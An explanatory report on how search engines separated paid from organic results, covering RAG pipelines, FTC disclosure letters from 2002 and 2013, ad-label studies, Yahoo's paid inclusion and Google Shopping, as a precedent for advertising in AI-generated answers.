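# Paid and organic search results as a precedent for advertising in retrieval-augmented AI answers

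## How search results and AI answers are assembled, and where payment can enter

A web search engine responds to a query with a ranked list of links, and its operator usually earns money by selling advertisements above or beside that list. The links that the operator chose without payment are called organic results. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and features such as AI Mode in Google Search, instead fetch documents and use a language model to write a prose answer from them. A source in that answer is also an organic result if nobody paid the operator to use it.

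Businesses want to appear in both search results and AI answers, and many will pay to do so. Search operators and regulators have long experience separating paid results from organic ones and catching people who secretly manipulate the organic ones. That experience is the closest precedent for advertising in AI answers. How much of it applies depends largely on how the two systems work and where payment can change the output of each.

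### From web page to list of results

Google's *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works* (2025) divides search into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. In the crawling stage, programs called crawlers download pages and follow the links on them to find more. Site owners can help by submitting a list of their pages, and they can also block crawlers from some or all of them. Crawlers do not download every page they find. An algorithm decides which sites they visit, how often, and how many pages they take from each.

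Indexing turns the downloaded pages into a database. Google's software analyses the text, images and video, groups near-identical pages, and picks one page from each group as the version it may show. Google compares the database to the index at the back of a book, with an entry for every word on every page. It covers hundreds of billions of pages. In addition to crawled pages, Google searches material from partnerships and from data feeds that outside organisations send in.

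Serving begins when somebody types a query. The software finds matching pages in the index and ranks them using hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong. The results page shows the ranked links, often with maps, images and advertisements around them.

Google says it does not accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher. Other search engines have sold both. In a 2002 letter, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) distinguished paid placement from paid inclusion. Paid placement is payment for a higher position in the list of results. Paid inclusion is payment to be in the pool from which the engine draws its results, or to be added to it sooner or more fully.

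Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing web pages, or the links that point to them, so that the pages rank higher among the organic results. It can be expensive, but the money goes to writers, programmers and consultants, not to the search operator. Plenty of SEO is harmless, and Google publishes advice on how to do it.

### From question to written answer

AI answers that draw on current documents usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own can write only from what it learned in training. In a RAG system, a separate component called the retriever scores documents against the question and selects some of them. The system then adds these to the model's context, the text it receives as input.

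A user's question often makes a poor search query, so many systems rewrite it first. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a researcher asking for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search provider the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after the first results come back, send narrower queries to other providers. Google's guide *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search* describes query fan-out, in which the model issues several related queries at once. A question about fixing a weedy lawn might produce queries about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. The first query is likely to bring in pages that sell herbicides, even though the user never mentioned them.

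Retrievers score documents in two main ways. Sparse retrieval scores a document by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to convert the question and each document into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then scores each document by how well its vector matches the question's, so a page about rucksacks can match a question about backpacks.

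Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who introduced RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, used dense retrieval and put the whole process into one formula:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over documents z

Here x is the question, z is a document and y is an answer. The left side is the probability that the system gives answer y to question x. The retriever supplies P(z | x), the weight that document z receives given the question. This weight grows with the match between the two vectors (it is proportional to the exponential of their inner product). The language model supplies P(y | x, z), the probability that it writes y when it has both the question and document z in its context. In practice the sum runs only over the few documents with the highest weights. Lewis and colleagues used five or ten in training, out of 21 million hundred-word passages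 from Wikipedia.

An invented example illustrates the formula. A shopper asks for a good two-person tent under $200. The retriever gives a weight of 0.5 to a glowing review of a tent called the Alder, 0.3 to a comparison of ten tents, and 0.2 to a forum thread about leaking Alders. The model recommends the Alder with probability 0.9 if it has the review, 0.3 if it has the comparison, and 0.1 if it has the thread. The overall chance that it recommends the Alder is 0.45 + 0.09 + 0.02, or 56%. Swapping the weights of the review and the thread lowers that chance to 32% without any change to the language model. Upstream retrieval influence means affecting the answer in this way, by changing which documents the retriever returns or how it ranks them.

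Many working systems do not calculate the sum. Developers often just insert the retrieved information into the prompt, as Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024) note in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*. One component still selects the evidence and another generates the answer from it.

Real systems also tend to have more steps between the two. *Re³Rank* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a fast retriever builds a pool of candidates and a more powerful reranker refines their order. Rumble, Gazdík and colleagues (2026) explain this split in *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs*, a study of product search. A dense retriever can compute and store its document vectors in advance. Their reranker, a cross-encoder, processes the question and a document together, which gives a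 better judgement of relevance but takes far too much computation to run over a whole index.

Even the reranked documents may not fit in the model's context. *RAISE* (2026), a study of how to choose among RAG designs, therefore includes a pruner, which shortens the text before the model writes. One of the pruner's instructions is to "select the minimal context needed to answer", which leaves much open to interpretation.

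Newer systems repeat these steps. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the fixed, single retrieval of traditional RAG with agents that control when, what and how to retrieve while they work on a question. A document that enters the context early can then affect later queries as well as the final text.

### One shopping question and four openings for money

Before a shopper asks the tent question, a search engine's crawlers have already collected pages from tent makers, shops, magazines and hiking forums. An AI assistant needs a similar pool. Google's AI features draw on the ordinary search index and can show a page only if it is in that index. ChatGPT combines web search with product data. According to OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*, retailers including Target and Best Buy have connected to ChatGPT's shopping system, which also already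 receives the catalogue of Shopify, a company that runs online shops for merchants. Payment can first affect results at this stage, when content enters the index. If an operator charged for taking in a product feed, or for reading a tent maker's site more often, that would be paid inclusion.

Rank comes next. The search engine orders its tent pages, and the retriever scores its candidates. An operator that sold this step in search would be selling paid placement. In a RAG system it could do the equivalent by letting an advertiser's bid raise a document's score, as several proposals for advertising auctions do. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, express this with a small change to the original formula. In the notation used above, and leaving out their term for the user's preferences, it becomes:

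P(y | x, s) = Σ P(D | x, s) × P(y | x, D), summed over sets of documents D

The new term s is a scoring function that depends on bids. It appears only in the retriever's factor, so payment changes which evidence the model receives, and the model then writes from it as usual.

Selection for the context has no real counterpart on a search page. A shopper who keeps scrolling can still find a tent ranked ninth in search results, but if the assistant passes five documents to the model, the sixth contributes nothing to the answer. A small change in score near the cut-off can therefore decide whether a tent appears at all. The reranker and the pruner can each reverse an earlier decision, so a payment that had no effect on the first ranking could still change which documents are selected.

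The last place payment can enter is the wording of the answer. A search engine mostly shows titles and extracts from other people's pages, whereas an assistant writes the description itself. It can mention the Alder first, call it good value and leave out the leaks. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that ChatGPT may shorten product titles and descriptions and add labels such as "Budget-friendly". It says this label might mean only that reviewers often mention good value, even if cheaper products exist. A tent maker would benefit from such a label. A woven ad is promotional material written into the text of an answer rather than placed in a separate unit.

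The model also uses what it learned in training at this step. OpenAI says that the choice of products shown depends partly on responses ChatGPT generates before it considers any new search results. A favourable remark about the Alder may therefore come from training rather than from a retrieved document.

Payment could enter at any of the four places, but this does not show that it does. OpenAI states that the product results in ChatGPT are not advertisements and are separate from them. Qiu and Mei surveyed the public documentation of the major assistants in May 2026 and found no working system that disclosed an auction for placing sponsored content inside generated text.

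### Who exerts the influence

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the probability that the system recommends a product when somebody has intervened on the product's behalf and the probability when nobody has. The definition does not specify who intervened, and they distinguish three origins.

In paid advertising, the familiar form, a tent maker pays the operator to promote its tent. In platform self-preferencing, no outsider pays. An operator that also runs a shop gives its own tents better scores or has the model describe them favorably. In third-party steering, outsiders change the web pages, product descriptions or other text that the system will retrieve, without the operator's cooperation. This can still involve payment, as when a tent maker pays a magazine for a flattering review and the assistant retrieves it as it would any other page. The operator earns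 nothing from that payment and may not know about it.

A shopper who reads that the Alder is the best choice cannot tell which of these led to the recommendation, but each calls for a different remedy. Qiu and Mei match paid advertising with disclosure, self-preferencing with antitrust enforcement, and outside steering with platform security. Requiring operators to label paid content does not address planted reviews. A promise to carry no advertising doesn't address them either, because outsiders can still steer an assistant that sells no ads.

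Generative engine optimisation (GEO) belongs mostly with the outsiders. It means changing web content so that AI answers cite or recommend it more often. The term comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). The border of this category seems blurry, because operators welcome some of the activity. Google's guide encourages site owners to improve their pages for its AI features, but it also classes making a separate page for every likely query in order to manipulate AI responses as spam. A tent maker who adds accurate measurements to a product page and one who publishes fake comparisons across the web are both trying to influence the retriever, but only the second is acting against the operator's wishes.

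### What the reader can see

In search, the shopper can compare the advertisements with the organic results beside them. If the sponsored tent is missing from the organic results, the shopper can see that and give the advertisement less weight. The page does not show which shops were never indexed or which organic results got their position through bought links. But an outsider can still record the organic list and compare it with the previous day's.

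A RAG answer combines search results into prose instead of listing them. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore could not measure a website's visibility by its average position on the page, as is usual in search. They instead used measures such as the share of the answer's words that fall in sentences citing the site, with a variant that gives earlier sentences more weight.

ChatGPT's web answers may include citations, along with a button that opens the cited sources and other relevant links. These show the shopper some of what the system found, but not which candidates the reranker dropped or how the retriever would have ordered the results without a payment. Qiu and Mei conclude that users cannot see commercial bias in retrieval, because the response reads as organic, and that detecting it would take access to indexes or ranking scores that outside auditors typically lack. A search engine can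 separate paid from unpaid results on the page with a label and a border. For an AI answer, the separation would have to exist inside the retrieval step, and it is unclear whether operators can build it there in a form that anyone else can check.

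## The FTC letters of 2002 and 2013: how paid search results came to be labelled

Search engines of the late 1990s mostly sold banner advertisements, which brought in revenue but no profit, according to the Computer History Museum. Labelling became an issue when search companies began to sell places in or beside the results.

### GoTo.com and early Google

GoTo.com sold positions in its search results to advertisers, who bid for search words. The company started in late 1997 as a project of idealab!, a Californian incubator for internet businesses, and showed a trial version at a conference in February 1998, according to its press release *GoTo.Com Announces First Round Of Financing Totaling More Than $6 Million*. Entrepreneur's *Pay To Play* reports that the highest bidders came first, then good sites that GoTo's editors had picked, then sites that paid nothing. If Ford outbid Chevrolet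 for "automobiles", Ford appeared at the top. GoTo printed the price of each paid position beside it.

Bill Gross, the chairman of idealab!, argued that letting sites bid for position would improve the results. Site owners were already fooling the ranking software by tricks such as hiding a popular word 1,000 times on a page. Gross reasoned that a site nobody wanted to visit would waste its money on a high position, so the most useful sites would bid the most. Time reported that critics compared this to a reference librarian recommending books according to what the publishers pay. Gross compared it to the Yellow Pages, whose readers know that the biggest advertisers get the best spots. His comparison seems fair for GoTo's own site, where anyone could see the prices. But GoTo also supplied results to other search engines, and on some of those it was hard to tell who had paid.

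There is also some evidence against the claim that willingness to pay tracks usefulness. Edelman (2014), in *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014*, recalls earlier research in which paid results failed safety tests, for problems such as viruses and spam, nearly twice as often as organic results for the same search terms. (Edelman has consulted for companies that compete with Google.)

By April 2000 advertisers had made 4 million bids for 500,000 keywords in GoTo's auction, at an average of 17 cents, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pay-Per-Click Concept Gets GoTo.com Farther*. GoTo's revenue rose from $822,000 in 1998 to $26.8 million in 1999, but it lost $29.3 million that year.

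Also in 1998, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* presented Google, then a Stanford prototype with a database of about 24 million pages. In an appendix, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page warned that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They wrote that users were unlikely to notice such a bias, since even experts find search engines very difficult to evaluate. They also argued that improving the results would reduce the operator's income, because consumers would need fewer advertisements to find what they wanted. They expected some advertising to remain, from firms with a new product or trying to win customers from a rival, but thought it crucial to have a competitive search engine that was transparent and academic.

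Two years later Google was selling advertisements itself. It refined GoTo's idea by placing the advertiser's link near the search results for a keyword, so that Petco might appear near the results for "kitten". By 2001 it was calling these "sponsored links", so users could see which links somebody had paid for. This addressed only part of the worry in the appendix, because the label does not show how much effort the operator puts into the organic results.

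### The complaint of 2001 and the staff's reply

On 16 July 2001 Commercial Alert, a campaign group founded by the consumer activist Ralph Nader, asked the FTC to investigate seven companies: AltaVista, AOL Time Warner, Direct Hit, iWon, LookSmart, Microsoft and Terra Lycos, which owned both HotBot and Lycos. The group alleged that the companies placed advertisements in search results without clearly disclosing them. It left out Google, which labelled its paid links, and GoTo, which showed the cost of its paid links, according to Information Today's *Consumer Watchdog Files Complaint Against Eight Search Engines for 'Crass Commercialism'* (2001).

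The companies disputed the charge. Microsoft pointed to a notice explaining that its "Featured Sites" came from MSN and its sponsors, and that it accepted payment for some of them. Chris Sherman, who wrote the Information Today article and was an editor at the trade site Search Engine Watch, thought the complaint was naive. He argued that telephone directories print paid entries in bold without labelling them as advertisements, and nobody is misled. Several of the companies were losing a lot of money, and Sherman thought a few advertisements were acceptable if they kept the companies open.

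The directory comparison depends on what users already know. A reader who sees a bold entry in a telephone book can guess that the business paid for it, but a site at the top of search results might be there because it is the best match. The FTC staff based their reply of 27 June 2002 on users' expectation that results are ranked by how well they match the search.

Their legal basis was Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, to their detriment. The argument then runs as follows:

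1. Search engines had historically ranked sites by relevance to the query, using algorithms or other objective criteria. Consumers could therefore reasonably expect any search engine to do so.
2. Selling a higher position departs from that practice. Consumers who do not know about the sale may believe that the search engine independently judged the top sites to be the most relevant.
3. The payment is likely to matter to consumers, so hiding it could deceive them. A search engine should therefore disclose it clearly and conspicuously.

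The staff supported the last step with older cases from other media. The FTC had acted against producers of infomercials that looked like independent television programmes, and against an advertisement that looked like an independently written magazine article. In both media, the audience could not tell that they were seeing advertising.

For evidence about users, the staff relied mainly on a national survey by Consumers Union, noting that there were very few studies. The survey found that 60% of US internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. A survey for the BBC put the figure at 71% in the UK. After the Consumers Union interviewers explained the practice, 80% of respondents said that disclosure was important. If a search engine clearly told them about such payments, 30% said they would be less likely to use it and 10% more likely, while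 56% said it would make no difference. This is good evidence that users did not know about the payments, but weaker evidence that knowing would change their behaviour. However, the question was about which search engine they would use, and a person could keep using the same one but skip its paid links.

The seven companies ran 12 search sites, 11 of which already placed paid rankings apart from the other results, usually above them, but the wording of the labels was a bigger problem. The staff thought that sites using "Sponsored Links" or "Sponsored Search Listings" were moving in the right direction. Other paid links appeared under headings such as "Recommended Sites", "Premier Listings", "Start Here", "News", "Resources" and "Spotlight", and some had no heading. The staff thought a proper label had to convey that a site ranked higher because it had paid. They would judge a disclosure by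 its prominence, placement, proximity to the claim it qualified, and whether consumers could easily understand it. They also found that none of the companies using paid inclusion explained it adequately.

The staff recommended no formal action, but said this was not a decision on whether the practices broke the law. They wrote to search engine companies asking them to review their sites, and allowed for flexibility because business models differed. No court or commission had ordered the companies to do what the staff asked.

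### The letters of 2013

The companies complied at first. By 2012 Danny Sullivan, the editor of the trade site Search Engine Land, was having trouble telling whether they still did. In *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, he asked the agency to review its guidelines. Two industry groups also wrote to the FTC. On 24 June 2013 the FTC's staff sent new letters to seven general search engines, including Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and to 17 of the busiest search sites for shopping, travel and local business.

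The staff wrote that they had observed "a decline in compliance". The shading behind advertisements had become so pale that people might not see it on many screens, and some text labels had shrunk. The staff cited a survey by the website SEO Book in which people failed to recognise the advertisements on a results page about half the time, according to Search Engine Land's *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After "Decline In Compliance"*.

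This time the staff gave advice on layout, recommending more prominent shading with a clear outline, a prominent border, or both. They also wanted a text label. According to *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry on the Need to Distinguish* (2013), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the label should state unambiguously that a result is advertising, be large enough to notice, and sit immediately in front of the advertisement or in the upper left corner of a block of them, and a search engine should use the same term throughout.

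Some of the guidance concerned search without a results page. A search engine that delivers results by voice should disclose advertisements aloud, at a volume and pace that an ordinary listener can follow. A social network that recommends restaurants a user's friends have enjoyed should mark any that it included or prioritised because of payment. In its press release, the FTC said that, as a general principle, paid results should be clearly distinguishable from natural ones whatever form search takes "now or in the future". The voice guidance is probably the closest to an AI answer, since neither format has a border or corner where a label could go.

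The new letters still left the companies considerable room to decide how to comply. Mary Engle, who headed the FTC's advertising practices division and signed the letters, told Search Engine Land that the staff did not mean the guidance to be completely specific. Each search engine had to make sure consumers understood the role of payment. If the FTC disagreed with a search engine's approach, Engle said, the FTC would have to show deception. In the covering letter to the specialised sites, Engle (2013) asked them to adjust their pages where the guidance applied to their business and said the staff would keep monitoring the area.

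### Whether users notice the labels

In its 2002 letter, the FTC assumed that a clear enough label would inform people. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012) tested this in *Advertising Disclosures* by varying the wording of labels on working search pages. They recruited participants through an online survey company and gave them a browser window to search in. Participants did not know that a server between them and the search engines was rewriting the advertisement labels. Each person saw "Sponsored links" (or the search engine's similar phrase), "Ads", or "Paid Advertisement", the wording the FTC had obtained in earlier cases in other media. The two tasks were to find three websites selling a particular inflatable mattress and to name three treatments for leukaemia.

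Edelman and Gilchrist kept 449 of the 723 people who finished, excluding those who had run no searches in the window, those who had seen no advertisements, and the heaviest clickers. After adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics, they estimated that the label "Paid Advertisement" reduced clicks on advertisements by 25% compared with "Sponsored links" and by 27% compared with "Ads". The effect came from the mattress task. People clicked few advertisements when searching for leukaemia treatments, and the label made no measurable difference in that task.

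These percentages depend a good deal on the adjustments. Without them, people clicked on advertisements an average of 2.3 times across the two tasks with the label "Sponsored links", 2.0 times with "Ads" and 1.9 times with "Paid Advertisement". "Paid Advertisement" still has an advantage over "Sponsored links" in these unadjusted averages, but almost none over "Ads".

Fewer clicks could also mean the blunter label scared people away from useful links. To check this, Edelman and Gilchrist asked participants afterwards how many advertisements they had clicked. People who had seen "Paid Advertisement" answered more accurately, which suggests they understood the page better, although only 233 sets of answers were usable. Clicks fell most among people without a college degree and people with little online experience. Google had changed its own label from "Sponsored links" to "Ads" in November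 2010, and the experiment found no significant difference between those two labels.

A larger test in Germany in December 2013 involved 1,000 people representative of the country's internet users. About 91% of them rated their own skill at searching with Google as good or very good. Researchers showed them five screenshots of Google results pages and asked them to mark either all the advertisements or all the unpaid results. Only 1.3% marked every area correctly on all five. The success rate was 35% on the easiest page and 7.6% on the hardest, which showed results for the query "buy laptop". The scoring was strict, since a person who found three advertisements but missed the fourth counted as having failed.

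The same participants also chose results for a calamari recipe search. Half saw the first two results marked as advertisements, and half saw the identical results without the markings. Among people who had reliably spotted advertisements in the screenshots, 64% chose the top result when it was unmarked and 22% when it was marked. Among everyone else, the figures were 58% and 40%. The markings had a much larger effect on people who could recognise them, but the effect on the others was still substantial. The participants were picking results on a screenshot, and real clicks might differ.

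Users' trust in Google may make the problem worse. Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) surveyed 2,012 German internet users and found that those who knew less about search engines were more likely to trust and use Google.

Some evidence suggests that users recognise advertisements and consider them on their merits, rather than clicking on them by mistake. In field experiments with restaurant advertisements on a mobile search service, the advertisers benefited mainly because users saw an advertisement and later clicked on the same restaurant's organic listing. The experiments covered only one service and one kind of product, though, and restaurant results may be easier to read than a page of mixed Google results.

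### Google's labels after the letters

Within months of the 2013 letters, Google began removing the shading that the FTC's staff had asked it to strengthen. The table draws on Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* for the years to 2020, on Edelman and Gilchrist for the wording in 2010, and on PPC Land (2025) for the latest change.

| Date | How Google marked text advertisements |
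| --- | --- |
| 2007 | Yellow background in place of blue |
| 2010 | Violet background; "Ads" in place of "Sponsored links" |
| 2011 | Yellow background again |
| 2013 | Paler yellow background |
| 2014 | No background; small yellow "Ad" label beside each advertisement |
| 2016 | Green "Ad" label, matching the web addresses in all results |
| 2017 | Green letters with a thin green border, on white |
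| 2019 | Black "Ad" label without a border, on mobile |
| January 2020 | The 2019 design on desktop, followed by complaints and new trials |
| October 2025 | One "Sponsored results" heading over a group of advertisements |

The yellow label was 40 pixels wide when the first users saw it in November 2013, but Edelman measured it at 22 pixels the following summer. At that size it covered 330 square pixels, whereas the old backgrounds had covered thousands. Google reportedly read the 2013 letter as letting it choose between visual cues and text labels. Edelman objected that the FTC staff had asked for a text label "in addition to" visual cues. The wording favours Edelman, but the staff had also written that a search engine could use any method that consumers would notice and understand, which gave Google's reading some support.

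Before Google removed the shading, Groupon, a site that sells discount vouchers, got about 15% more clicks from Google's organic results than from paid ones. After the change, it was at one point getting 75% more clicks from the paid results, according to figures from its director of product management, which Edelman reports. Three months later, most users had nearly returned to their old habits. These figures come from one company's traffic, not a controlled experiment, but they fit the idea that people learn to recognise a particular design and have to start again when it changes, as Google's often does.

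Search Engine Land found in *After FTC Guidelines, Ad Demarcations In Search Engine Results Have Become More Muted* that shading had nearly vanished from text advertisements on Google, Bing and Yahoo about two years after the 2013 letters. Bing still used a light green background on mobile, and Yahoo's mobile label was a very light grey.

Google has defended its changes with its own tests. In 2016 it said that the green label did not affect users' ability to tell paid results from organic ones, according to Search Engine Land's *Official: Google is rolling out green "Ad" label globally*. For the 2019 design it reported that most users found websites easier to identify and that more than two-thirds found results quicker to scan. Neither 2019 finding shows whether users recognised the advertisements. Edelman argues more generally that less visible disclosures tend to bring more clicks on advertisements,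 so a company that tests designs by counting clicks will record a less visible disclosure as an improvement.

Google's change of October 2025 went partly in the other direction. It replaced the "Sponsored" tag on each text advertisement with a single larger heading that stays on the screen as the user scrolls, and added a button that collapses the advertisements. Google said that in testing the design helped people navigate the top of the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Officially Launches Grouped Ad Label For Search Ads* (2025) noted that the hide button comes after the advertisements and suggested that the real aim was more clicks. A large heading that remains visible seems closer to what the FTC's staff asked for in 2013 than a 22-pixel label, but the individual advertisements no longer carry their own labels.

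Google has since tried similar headings in AI Mode. *Google AI Mode test groups shopping ads under one Sponsored heading* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test that a reporter spotted on 28 October 2026, in which a row of products had "Sponsored" above the paid items and "All products" above the unpaid ones. In a row of outdoor cushions, three paid products came first, and only one unpaid product was visible without scrolling. The paid items had lost their separate tags, so the items themselves differed only in title colour, which was blue for paid products and black for unpaid ones. "All products" is a strange name for a group that excludes the paid ones, and a shopper could easily miss that it means "unpaid".

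In two other tests that autumn, Google made paid material look more like the content around it. *Google Testing Sponsored Products Block That Looks Like Organic Product Grid* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that one test put sponsored products in ordinary search into a grid like the one Google uses for free listings. *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) describes advertisements that look like a normal AI Mode response, with ordinary text links, under the word "Sponsored". Google can still put a heading over such an advertisement because it knows which text is paid and keeps that text in one place.

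## Paid inclusion and Google Shopping: paying to be in the pool of results

Under paid inclusion, someone pays to add a page to the search index, and the page then competes with all the others for a place among the ordinary results. The paid results are usually scattered as a result, so they can't be grouped under a "Sponsored" heading. Of the older practices, paid inclusion most resembles payment for retrieval in an AI assistant, because the money changes which documents the system can choose from and may leave no visible sign on the page.

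### How search engines sold it

Inktomi, AltaVista and FAST began selling paid inclusion in 2000, according to ClickZ's *Yahoo Drops Paid Inclusion*. Site owners could pay for a quicker review of their pages, more frequent crawler visits, or a deeper crawl of their site. Sullivan recalls in MarTech's *Once Deemed Evil, Google Now Embraces "Paid Inclusion"* (2012) that these companies promised searchers the freshest and most comprehensive collection of pages, while warning publishers that the crawler might miss their pages or be slow to update them.

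Yahoo's version, Site Match, started in March 2004. Yahoo had recently bought Inktomi and Overture (the renamed GoTo.com), and had just replaced Google's results on its site with its own. Site Match merged three older inclusion programmes. Baker's *Overture Site Match* lists its prices: $49 a year for the first page, $29 each for the next nine, and $10 for each page after that, plus a fee for every click. A tent maker with 20 pages would have paid $410 a year and 15 cents a click, the rate for sports and outdoor goods. Clothing, electronics and travel cost 30 cents a click. *Yahoo Stakes Out Paid Search Path* (Hicks, 2004) reported that sites with 1,000 pages or more paid only by the click, at up to $1. In return, Yahoo guaranteed to update the pages every 48 hours. It let some non-profit organisations and public bodies, such as the Library of Congress, submit material for free.

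### What Yahoo said about ranking

Yahoo maintained that the fee bought entry to the index and did not affect ranking. Chris Bolte, a vice president at Overture, told Hicks that the ranking algorithm ignored whether a listing was paid or free, and that paid pages made up about 1% of the index. A Yahoo representative posting on the forum WebmasterWorld as Tim (2004) wrote in *More Answers to Members Question from Yahoo!* that "Site Match is not advertising", since nobody had to pay to be in the index. If an owner stopped paying, the page stayed in the index if the free crawler had already found it. Otherwise, it dropped out until the crawler found it.

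Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. One forum member asked whether site owners had to stop paying for a page, and see whether it kept its position, to learn if it would be included for free. Tim replied that Yahoo was looking into ways to show this.

Even if Yahoo kept its promise, payment could still change the results. A page outside the index has no rank, and a page that the crawler rereads every two days can match a query about a new product before a rival's page does. Large advertisers also got an account representative and could send their pages as a data feed. Another forum member objected that these advertisers would adjust their feeds until their pages ranked at the top. Sullivan later wrote that paid inclusion at Yahoo had in effect become "an approved cloaking system" (cloaking means giving a search engine different content from what visitors see). On that account, payment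 gave advertisers better tools for ranking well, so it could improve their positions even if the algorithm did not use payment as a ranking factor.

Under the older flat fees, some marketers had used paid inclusion to tune pages for a high position regardless of relevance and had then stopped paying, according to ClickZ's *Yahoo's New Paid Inclusion*. The crawler usually found the tuned page and kept it. Yahoo argued that charging per click would discourage such tuning, because nobody wants to pay for visitors who came by mistake. But the new fee also meant Yahoo earned more when paid pages ranked higher. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Jupiter Research, told Hicks that paid inclusion gave the appearance of a conflict of interest even if Yahoo didn't favour paid pages. He thought it was "almost like paying them to do their own job".

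Microsoft and Ask Jeeves dropped their paid inclusion programmes in 2004. Yahoo kept its programme, later called Search Submit, until 31 December 2009, by which time it charged larger sites up to $5,000 a month. ClickZ reported that the programme was mildly profitable. Yahoo said it was ending the programme to concentrate on its core business, but in July 2009 it had also agreed to take its organic results from Microsoft's Bing, and would soon have no index of its own in which to sell places. Crawlers had also improved. Amanda Watlington, a search consultant, said that paid inclusion had once been a way to get "very large clients with very bad Web sites indexed", and that the industry no longer needed it.

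### The FTC's graded rule

In their 2002 reply to Commercial Alert, the FTC staff treated paid inclusion more leniently than paid placement. What a search engine had to disclose depended on what the payment did:

- If paid inclusion leaves the ranking undistorted, it can benefit consumers by adding sites to the database that might otherwise be missing. The staff suggested that a search engine might even use this as a selling point.
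- If it distorts the ranking, the search engine should prominently disclose the programme or its effect on the ranking.
- If every site in the database has paid, the search engine is "essentially an advertising medium" and should disclose that.

In all three cases, the staff wanted users to be able to find an explanation of the programme easily, but did not prescribe its form. Beverly Thomas, one of the FTC attorneys responsible, said in ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 3* (2002) that search engines did not have to identify each paid page or separate paid pages from the others. Sullivan, who wrote the article, would have preferred a small icon beside each paid page, so that users could see at a glance whether paying sites dominated the results.

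The staff found that no company explained paid inclusion adequately, partly because headings such as "Matching Sites" and "Reviewed Web Sites" did not tell users that some or perhaps all of the sites had paid to be there. Some search engines took listings from another company's paid programme and indicated this only with that company's logo, or a "Powered By" line, at the bottom of the page.

The rule depends on whether payment distorts the ranking, which usually only the search engine knows. By Yahoo's own account, Site Match belonged in the mildest category. AltaVista's programme seems to have been worse. Sinclair (2004), in *Regulation of Paid Listings in Internet Search Engines*, reports that it guaranteed inclusion and that paying sites might also rank higher. Users could not have seen this difference on the results pages.

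Yahoo mixed the Site Match pages in with other results and put its explanation behind a "What is this?" button. According to MediaPost's *Just an Online Minute Paid Inclusion Redux*, Yahoo said this followed the FTC's guidance, which was a fair reading given what Thomas had said. It is less clear whether the button informed anyone. MSN Search had once put an "About" link next to its "Featured Sites" heading, but so few people clicked it that Microsoft removed it for a while.

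### Google's free product search becomes a paid one

Google was the main holdout against paid inclusion. When Site Match appeared, Tim Armstrong, who ran Google's advertising sales, told Hicks that the practice was "fuzzy on the guidelines of separating church and state". The next month Google filed to go public. In Google's *Form S-1* (2004), under the heading "Don't be evil", the founders wrote that they took no payment for search results "or for inclusion or more frequent updating". They compared the results to newspaper articles that advertisers cannot influence, and the company said it applied the same principles to each of its products. One of these was Froogle, a search engine for goods sold online. Google told investors that Froogle's users could be confident of relevant and unbiased results because merchants did not pay to be included.

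Google dropped this policy for product search eight years later. Google's *Building a better shopping experience* (2012), published on 31 May, announced that Google Product Search, Froogle's successor, would become Google Shopping and move to "a purely commercial model". Google (2012) confirmed that autumn that, from 17 October, its US shopping results would come only from merchants who bought its product advertisements. Google would rank these results by relevance, with merchants' bids as an additional factor. The ordinary web results would not change.

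Search Engine Land's *Google Product Search To Become Google Shopping, Use Pay-To-Play Model* reports that tens of thousands of merchants had been appearing in Google's product search for free. Google argued that merchants who paid would keep their prices and stock information up to date. The argument had some merit, because many merchants had ignored Google's instruction to include tax and shipping costs, and a merchant removed from a free service could easily come back. But Bing's shopping search still accepted free listings, so charging everyone was not the only option. Sullivan had valued the old service for finding odd products that Amazon lacked, and asked whether the paid version would be as comprehensive. Sameer Samat, who ran Google Shopping, said that it was hard to speculate.

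Google denied that this was paid inclusion. It told Sullivan that the term had historically meant paid results that looked no different from organic ones, whereas Google labelled its own. Susan Wojcicki, a senior vice president, gave investors the same definition, as Search Engine Land's *On Google Earnings Call, Google Ignores FTC Definition Of "Paid Inclusion"* reported. Sullivan replied that the FTC's definition concerned what the money bought and did not mention labels. He was clearly right about the definition, and "paid inclusion" was if anything too mild a term, because merchants had to pay to get into the pool and a higher bid could then raise their position, which is paid placement. Google Shopping also fits the third case in the FTC's rule, since every merchant in it had paid.

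Google's labels were better than those of most competitors, as Sullivan acknowledged, but they had gaps. On its main results page, Google put the word "sponsored" on the new shopping boxes and on its boxes for flights, hotels and financial products. In the flight, hotel and financial boxes, a short notice appeared if the user pointed at the word. Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's search products, said the company had chosen the word "to be super safe", because the listings depended on deals with data providers. The notice omitted what share of the listings came from companies that had paid, and whether companies that had not paid could appear. People who went straight to Google's hotel or flight search found no disclosure.

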